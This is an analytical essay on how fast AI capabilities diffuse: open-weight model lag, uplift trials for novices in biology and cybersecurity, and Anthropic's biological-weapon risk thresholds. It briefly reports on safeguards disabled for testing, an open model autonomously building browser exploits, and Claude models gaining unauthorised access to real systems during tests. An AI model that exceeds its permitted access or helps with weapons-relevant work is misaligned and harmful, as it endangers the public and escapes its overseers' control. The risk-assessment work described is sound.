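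Other successes also owe much to coaching. Xie Jun of China became women's world champion in 1991 with the support of a state training programme, before strong engines were common. Uzbekistan's very young team won the 2022 Olympiad as the fourteenth seed, but the country had inherited a Soviet chess tradition. The best evidence that machines help where coaching is scarce is still Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that gains were larger in countries with fewer chess events. This suggests that engines have modestly helped expertise spread across countries.

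### How far behind are open AI models?

Nobody outside IBM or DeepMind could use Deep Blue or the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, but anyone with an internet connection can use a leading general-purpose language model as soon as its developer sells access. The developer can still refuse requests or close accounts. Users can avoid these limits with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The delay before unrestricted access is therefore the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability.

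Estimates of that delay use several methods. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a combined index and finds when a closed model first matched it. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar method with its own index and reports an average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task AI can complete. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compares scores on 17 separate benchmarks.

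Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise estimates for cyber tasks from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Epoch.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
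| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

The public and private benchmarks give quite different estimates, and the public ones probably overstate how good open models are. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which can make a model look better than it is on unfamiliar work. If open-weight developers do this more than others, the 8 to 10 months from private benchmarks are closer to what a user with a new problem would experience.

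Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the date of the measurement. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable on November 4, 2026, it matched the score of a closed model released 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. It grows by a day every day until the next release. If a new open leader appears every $T$ days and is $L_0$ days behind at launch, the average lag is

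$$\bar{L} = L_0 + \frac{T}{2}$$

With a launch lag of 64 days and a new leader every 90 days, users are on average 109 days behind, or about three and a half months. A developer can therefore be right to say its model is only two months behind at launch, even though users are further behind on average.

In Raschka's figures, the lag also varies a lot by the country where the model was made. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. Someone who couldn't use Chinese models, or didn't want to, would have waited about three months longer. Past launches don't show a steady trend: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and the first Kimi K3 was 95.

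It is unclear whether open models are catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2025 estimate that they lag by about three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the later gap as slightly wider. *How far behind are open models* also finds that the gap has grown since DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. But in cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute found that the gap had narrowed after standing at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

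Mozilla's figures imply that open models should overtake closed ones fairly soon. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that their tasks are

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. When a closed model can do 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open model can do tasks of about 7 hours. But Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at only 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. That is a lot of weight to put on two short trends, especially as other measures show the gap growing, and Mozilla is a committed supporter of open software.

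All these estimates exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, the interval from first private success to public availability, which the table for games shows, would be longer than three or four months.

### What runs on a home computer?

Open-weight does not mean that a model runs on a laptop. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even if each takes up only half a byte, the model needs

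$$1.1 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 550 \text{ gigabytes}$$

of memory. A top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32. An individual can rent a server big enough for Ergo, but could not run it at home as chess players run Stockfish.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A copy of Epoch's analysis on Longterm Wiki gives a range of 6 to 12 months for a card costing under $2,500. Epoch adds that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer. The estimate is from 2025, and the largest open models have since become much bigger, so it is a weaker guide to 2027 than the estimates for open-weight models of any size.

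*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that a given level of benchmark performance becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper this fast.

These figures suggest that within a year of a capability going on sale, and often within six months, a determined person can usually get something similar without the developer's permission. This is faster than the spread of superhuman Go, and much faster than the first spread of superhuman chess.

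### Access, use and success

Access is only the first step, though, as the chess players who never opened Lichess's free engine analysis show. Whether a capability changes what people achieve also depends on how many use it seriously and how many of those succeed. For a population of $N$ people,

$$\text{number who succeed} = N \times a \times u \times s$$

Here $a$ is the share of people with access, $u$ is the share of those with access who use the tool seriously, and $s$ is the share of serious users who reach the threshold. Both $u$ and $s$ have to be shares of the previous group, because multiplying by the share of all people who would succeed would count the earlier steps twice.

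Suppose that a tool starts out expensive and later becomes cheap, and that agents eventually do most of the work. The figures are invented.

| | Access ($a$) | Serious use ($u$) | Success ($s$) | Successes per million people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expensive tool | 5% | 40% | 10% | 2,000 |
| Cheap tool | 80% | 5% | 8% | 3,200 |
| Cheap agent that does most of the work | 80% | 5% | 40% | 16,000 |

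When the tool becomes cheap, access grows 16-fold but successes grow by only 60%. People who pay a lot for a tool usually have a use for it, and most people who get it later don't. A forecast that holds $u$ and $s$ constant while access spreads would predict 32,000 successes, ten times too many.

The three shares also need separate forecasts because they respond to different things. Access depends on releases, prices and hardware, and the trends above allow a reasonable guess. Serious use depends on motives and habits. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening is not a serious user for most purposes. Testing success requires having people attempt the task. In games, success ranged from nearly certain for someone who copied every move to very unlikely for someone who got two hints against a far stronger opponent.

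Access also stops being informative as it approaches 100%. Once 80% of people have a tool, extending it to everyone can raise the number of successes by at most a quarter. Rates of use and success could still grow many times over, but much less is known about them.

Even a careful forecast of this kind has a wide margin of error. If each share is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of

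$$2^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 3.3$$

A forecaster who underestimates the number of serious users will probably also underestimate their chance of success, because an easier tool raises both.

### Does human change set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly, and that this will limit how quickly AI changes society. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but not beyond human control.

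Their example is medicine. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A simple formula shows how much such a step matters. If AI makes a share $f$ of a project $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If AI can do 60 days' worth of a 100-day project ten times faster, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, which is only 2.2 times faster overall. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 40 days of meetings, approvals and experiments. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to find out which parts of those 40 days can safely be shortened.

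The opposing argument is that agents remove the need for people to learn. A person who uses a chatbot to break into a computer system has to understand the advice, carry it out and notice what went wrong. An agent can do all of this itself. In the table above, this change corresponds to the rise in $s$ from 8% to 40%.

There is some evidence that this has begun. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by itself, for about $1,000 each. It inferred the flaws from published repairs that had not yet reached users. This used to be a job for specialists, but now anyone who can run the model can at least attempt it, and the price will probably fall.

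The Firefox test is also unusually favourable to agents, because the repair shows where to look and it is easy to check whether an attack works. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Epoch got a similar result when six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the models could not yet replace the staff.

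Such verdicts can become outdated quickly. The same newsletter reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This doesn't contradict Kapoor and colleagues, because success in a game is easy to check, but it shows that models may go from failure to near-mastery of such tasks within months.

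Much of the dispute arises because the two sides consider different outcomes. Kapoor and colleagues focus mainly on the transformation of medicine, law and government, where many people have to agree before anything changes. The case for agents is strongest for a task that one person can hand over completely. Games provide examples of both slow and fast change. A 1500-rated player who copies an engine's moves plays at a superhuman level the same evening, while professionals who wanted to play better by themselves needed years. Copying requires no human change, because the engine does the whole task and nobody has to approve the result.

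Even then, someone has to want the result, think of using an agent and give it a suitable goal. In online chess, letting an engine choose the moves is free and takes no skill, yet most people don't appear to cheat, because they don't want a copied win. In the formula, agents mainly raise $s$, and they raise $u$ only among people who already want the outcome.

The answer to the dispute should therefore depend on the task. For work that needs laboratories, customers or official approval, the human and organisational steps are likely to limit progress for years, unless agents take over those steps too. If agents could also do 30 of the 40 remaining days of work in the example above ten times faster, the project would take 19 days instead of 46. For work done entirely on a computer with a clear test of success, the open-weight lag of a few months may be a better guide to the delay than the years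 people need to learn.

A useful test would give the same agent to novices and experts and compare their success rates with the agent's own. If novices do almost as well as experts, learning is no longer the bottleneck for that task. If they do much worse, success still depends on the user, and cheaper access will spread the tool faster than the ability to use it.

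## What have uplift studies in biology and cybersecurity found?

An uplift study tests whether people achieve more with AI than with ordinary resources. Researchers recruit people who lack a skill and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use search engines, videos, textbooks and other online material, and the other can also use AI models. Both groups attempt the same tasks, ideally graded by people who don't know which participants had AI. Random assignment avoids the self-selection that weakens much of the evidence from chess.

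Participants can use the AI throughout, so these studies measure how well people perform with it, not the skill they retain without it. This suits the studies' purpose, because someone who wants to cause harm has no reason to stop using the AI. Researchers also often disable some of the models' safeguards, because some users find ways around refusals, and a model that refused to answer would look harmless even if it could help.

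Developers use the results to decide how much protection a model needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets capability thresholds in advance and applies stronger safeguards to models that may have reached them. It combines uplift trials with automated tests, outside assessments and sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It may skip the trials for a model that is no more capable than the best existing ones, because they would be unlikely to change its conclusion.

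Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier published trials, such as those of Soice and colleagues (2023) and Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), mostly tested whether AI helped people find information or write plans. The few hands-on laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

Developers' own trials were small too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan, some with the internet alone and some with a Claude model without safeguards. In groups that small, one unusually able participant can shift the result. The institute listed no such trial by six other developers. Anthropic's trials still contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The model's *System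 card* (2025) concluded that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, though half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

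Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for parts of a difficult virology procedure. Before being randomly assigned to groups, everyone received safety training and four hours of practice with AI models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be from under 2% to about 17%.

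People with AI did better at one of the central tasks, cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. This was the only statistically significant difference in success rates, with a p-value of 0.025, and it is weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues compared success rates on four tasks. If AI made no difference to any of them, the chance that at least one of four independent comparisons would look this good is

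$$1 - 0.975^4 \approx 0.10$$

Leaving out people who stopped attending can also reintroduce self-selection. But the evidence of a benefit is still strongest for cell culture, because participants with AI also mastered it about six days sooner on average.

### Further along, but rarely finished

The trial found more signs of a benefit in how far people got through the tasks than in whether they finished them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that accounts for this, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

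AI can help people get further in a task without noticeably increasing the number who finish it. Suppose AI raises the chance of reaching the last step from 50% to 70%, but only 10% of those who reach it succeed, with or without AI. The overall success rate rises from 5% to 7%. In a group of 76, that means about five people succeed instead of about four, a difference no trial of this size could detect.

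The researchers also combined all five tasks in an analysis designed after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but AI is unlikely to make success more than about two and a half times as likely. The estimate depends on the tasks being similar enough that results on one are informative about the others.

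People with more biology experience, more AI experience or better reasoning scores showed no sign of benefiting more from AI. This result covers only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks to make the comparison.

### How much does the null result rule out?

Far fewer people completed the central tasks than anyone had expected.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
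| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI. But the ratio they predicted is within the trial's confidence interval, so the main result does not rule out AI doubling a novice's chances. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

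Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI either makes no difference or doubles the success rate, and considered the two equally likely. Nine people succeeded, in two groups of almost equal size. Each of the nine had about a 1/2 chance of coming from the AI group if AI makes no difference, and a 2/3 chance if it doubles the rate. The probability that exactly four of them came from that group is

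$$126 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 \approx 0.246 \qquad\qquad 126 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.102$$

The probability of a doubling should therefore fall from 50% to 0.102/(0.102 + 0.246), or about 29%. The trial is evidence against a large effect, but far from enough to rule one out.

A clearer answer would take many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group would need about

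$$n \approx (1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{0.066 \times 0.934 + 0.132 \times 0.868}{(0.132 - 0.066)^2} \approx 250$$

participants, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. An easier set of tasks would also help, since more people would succeed, but it would be less like the procedure that worries biosecurity experts.

The trial also left out some of the real difficulty, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or carry a single project from start to finish. It used models from mid-2025, more than a year behind today's, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

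### Novices answering questions on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to do coding tasks with or without AI. Another ten people, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Comparing each person's results across the two conditions removes differences in ability between people, but ten people is a small sample.

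After adjustment for differences between people and questions, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the chances of success to failure in each group:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

With $p_0$ at 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 makes $p_1$ about 18%. Novices with AI were therefore right about three and a half times as often, which is still a large gain.

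On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other test sets where the two groups could be compared. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these results don't show that novices with AI would match experts who had more time, let alone experts who also used AI.

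The models often did better alone than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model adds value on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found the exam's questions posted online, which may explain part of the advantage.

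AI did not help on one long design exercise, where people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it 58.2%. Flaws in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. Zhang and colleagues had also given all participants the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed most of the difficulty. If so, uplift depends heavily on the comparison group, because AI helps people who would otherwise have to search for the right source much more than people who already have it.

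### Why did the two trials give such different results?

Both trials offered much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so stronger models don't explain the difference. Chance could explain part of it. The odds ratio in the computer-based study could be as low as 2.63, which would mean that people were right about 2.4 times as often with AI. The estimate for a typical laboratory task could be as high as 2.62. The two ranges barely overlap, so the tasks themselves probably mattered too.

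People can hand in the AI's answer on a written test. Zhang and colleagues found that novices' answers became longer and more structured with AI, and often contained text the models had written. Laboratory work requires the user to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video shows what good technique looks like.

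A novice in a laboratory first has to work out what to ask, whereas an expert who wrote a test question has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms. Beginners also struggle to judge the advice, and the models often made mistakes on the DNA assembly task. People with AI ordered supplies sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right ones.

Using the AI more did not seem to help in the laboratory trial. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the heaviest users did no better at cell culture than the lightest. Participants who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit. Better training might have helped, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

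A high score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a novice could do the practical work. But written tests show what information people can get, and that information can change quickly. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic tested in 2026, scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test by itself, about twice the score of the novices who used the best models of 2025.

### Two thresholds for biological weapons

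Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of known types. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

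The thresholds require different studies. A trial with novices is relevant to CB-1 but provides little evidence about CB-2, which depends on whether capable scientists can do without a rare kind of colleague.

Anthropic finds it hard to determine whether its recent models reach CB-1, so it treats them as if they do, without claiming to have shown it. This decision is compatible with the null result in the laboratory, even setting aside that these models are newer than those tested there. When a missed danger could kill many people, it makes sense to add safeguards before anybody has proved them necessary.

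Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) confirms that the company has changed the wording of the higher threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the old version covered models that could significantly help people who want to develop new weapons, while the new one covers only models that can replace scarce experts. A model could save a team developing such weapons months of work and still not reach the new threshold.

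The wording may well have decided whether Claude Mythos 5 was judged to have reached CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Under the old wording, as Mowshowitz describes it, that would have been a strong reason to say the model had crossed the threshold.

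### What Anthropic concluded about its latest models

In September 2026, Anthropic asked experts to rate Claude Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4. One chemistry expert gave it a 0, while two others found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, so the ratings depend a good deal on the rater.

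Anthropic also tested whether AI could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented threat to agriculture. Two of the five teams included a specialist in the relevant field. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

Five teams are too few to settle the question. Even if the two specialist teams had finished first and second, that result would occur by luck alone one time in ten. Every team also had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how much the model added. Anthropic did find that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward, which is a good reason to think that expertise still matters.

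Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also treated that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. The weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 included poor strategic judgment and a lack of original ideas, and Opus 5.5 shared several of those weaknesses.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from its system card. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still tended to overestimate how new its ideas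 were.

These estimates suggest a large saving of time, but they are opinions about what would have happened without the model. The laboratory trial is a reason to be careful with such opinions, because over its eight weeks people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Giving the same task to teams without the model would be slower and more expensive, but it would measure the time saved.

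Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not reach CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its mind. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are hard to repeat for every new model, and outsiders can't easily check them.

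### What the judgments mean for users

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with a beneficial purpose can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

Strong protections also block legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. If the cut mostly removed false alarms, most of the blocked requests had been harmless.

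It is hard to say how well safeguards stop a determined user. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them, but a participant who never triggered a refusal would have had nothing to report. This evidence is therefore too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the safeguards barely worked. The study also used models from 2025.

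The people who misuse AI may not be novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Trials with beginners can't show how much AI would help such scientists.

### Cybersecurity

Someone attacking a computer system can delegate the practical steps to an AI agent, which no novice in a biology laboratory could do in 2025. A cybersecurity study therefore needs to measure both how much the AI adds and how much the person still contributes.

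*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) follows one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used a set of AI agents in capture-the-flag exercises, which are legal hacking puzzles. The student tried to approach the level of a national competition, and Schachner combined performance scores with the student's reflections on learning and working with the AI. A case study like this can show where a beginner gets stuck or relies too much on the agents, but it can't measure uplift because it had no comparison group, and the student might have made good progress with ordinary tutorials.

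Tests of agents working alone, including GLM 5.3's working Firefox attacks, provide more evidence about what a user could delegate. Anthropic's models have improved quickly. In June 2026 Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing attack code, and by September Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic reported. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack, but most attackers can do damage with known ones.

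Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet.

An agent's score is a rough guide to what a novice could achieve by delegating a similar task entirely to the agent. The score could overstate this, because experts design the tests and give the agent a precise goal and suitable tools. It could also understate what a user who knows when to step in could achieve. The comparison suggested earlier, between novices and experts using the same agent, would show which error is larger.

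Protection against misuse may depend heavily on filters outside the model. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work. Anthropic has temporarily made the filters on the released version more cautious while it works to reduce false alarms.

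## How far do the lessons from games carry over to dangerous domains?

A chess player can find out about a mistake within seconds and easily try again. In a laboratory, a failure may take days to show, and a novice can't tell from a dead cell culture which step killed it. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues could repeat each task as often as they liked, but some procedures took several days, so they got far fewer attempts in eight weeks than an online chess player can get in a weekend. They also had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, whereas a chess player can always see every legal move.

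Dangerous projects may also need scarce materials, partners who trust each other, and secrecy, and chess records contain nothing comparable to these obstacles. Secrecy makes practice harder, because each attempt may attract attention, and makes it risky to ask a colleague what went wrong. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports experts' views on how AI might affect ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The experts noted that the hardest part of joining an established ransomware group is not technical. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also questioned whether groups would attack much more often even if AI saved them time, since more attacks could draw attention.

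Writing the attack itself is much more like a game. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the software and see immediately whether the attack works. Games are therefore a better guide to the technical side of cybersecurity than to laboratory work, but a poor guide to the rest of a criminal operation.

### Many steps, or one hard one

In *Who Should We Fear More*, a 2020 paper on biological risk, Sandberg and Nelson model a harmful project as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They assume that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. If the chain is long, whoever succeeds is probably powerful, but as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source of harm.

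Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a specialist completes each step with probability 0.9 and an amateur with probability 0.5, and there are 100 amateurs for every specialist. With ten steps, the expected numbers of successes are

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad\qquad 100 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.10$$

so specialists succeed more than three times as often as all the amateurs together. If AI reliably takes over five of the steps for everyone, the numbers become 0.59 and 3.1, and amateurs account for about five successes out of six.

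Montague (2023) notes the original paper's caveat that one step much harder than the others could overturn the conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. If amateurs have only a 1% chance of completing one of the five remaining steps, their expected successes fall from 3.1 to 0.06, and specialists again have far more. Which steps AI takes over therefore matters a great deal. A chess engine takes over every step, but in the laboratory trial AI only helped people get further, and few finished.

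### A shared gain and a fixed threshold

If all chess players improve equally, none gains an advantage over the others. But a harmful act only requires a certain level of skill, so a shared improvement can matter a lot by bringing more people up to that level.

Suppose skill at some dangerous task follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares three ways AI could raise that skill.

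| Who gains | Average gain | Standard deviation afterwards | Share above 1 | Share above 2 | Share above 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.135% |
| Everyone gains 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.62% |
| A gain of 1 at the mean falls steadily to 0 at a skill of 3 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0.135% |
| Only people above 2 gain, by 1 each | 0.02 | 1.06 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

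In the third row, a person who starts with skill $x$ gains $1 - x/3$ and ends up at

$$x + 1 - \frac{x}{3} = 1 + \frac{2x}{3}$$

With this AI, only people who start above 1.5 end above 2, and 6.7% of people start that high. To end above 3, a person must already start above 3, so the AI adds no one who can do a task that requires a skill of 3. The uniform gain in the second row makes the number of people who can do that task 4.6 times as large, although this AI's average gain is twice as big and it shrinks the skill gap by a third.

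The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on averages. The average gain is only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, too small for an ordinary trial to detect, but the number of people above 3 rises 17-fold.

The number of people who can succeed therefore depends on how much AI helps those just short of the threshold, and neither the average gain nor the skill gap is enough to determine it. But nobody knows where the thresholds for real attacks lie, or whether skill follows a normal curve that far from the mean, so the table can't predict actual numbers.

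Defenders may gain too. If AI raises attackers' skill by $g$ and better defences raise the threshold from $t$ to $t + d$, the share of people who can succeed is

$$1 - \Phi(t + d - g)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$. With $t = 3$ and both $g$ and $d$ equal to 0.5, the share is back to 0.135%, and the gains cancel out much as they do in chess ratings.

In cybersecurity, defenders could plausibly gain as much from AI as attackers, because both sides can use the same tools to find flaws, but only once the repairs reach users. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that the technologies that could help design dangerous organisms can also speed up vaccines, diagnostic tests and treatments. But vaccines still have to be tested and manufactured, so attackers could have the advantage for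 a long time even if defenders eventually gain as much.

### Do the motivated few gain more?

Most people might get nothing from an AI while a few determined ones get a lot, and for misuse those few matter most. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had worked on uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, and note that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than average effects, yet researchers cannot recruit real attackers and have to study students or professionals instead.

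Some evidence fits the idea that motivation matters. Go professionals, who play for a living, improved a great deal in the opening, while casual chess players on Lichess showed no gain from engine feedback once researchers corrected for self-selection. But the professionals were also more skilled and studied for years rather than weeks. Riedl and Bogert found that stronger players were more willing to review their losses, and their correction barely changed this difference. This supports the view that skilled people use AI better, but doesn't show that they learn more from it.

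The laboratory trial hints at something similar. The published totals imply that among people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, only 2 of 13 with AI and 2 of 12 without it mastered cell culture. AI therefore made a visible difference only among people who kept coming. That is partly inevitable, because people who leave can't finish, with or without AI. Among regular attenders, the success rate with AI was 1.28 times the rate without it, compared with 1.25 times among all participants, so persistence hardly changed the relative benefit.

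However, Ben-Moshe and Genesove found no sign that a keen minority of chess players pulled ahead after 2020. Heavier AI use in the laboratory didn't clearly help either, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit.

There is also reason to expect *less* uplift among determined people, because they make good use of other resources too. Riedl and Bogert give this explanation for why engine feedback seemed to add nothing.

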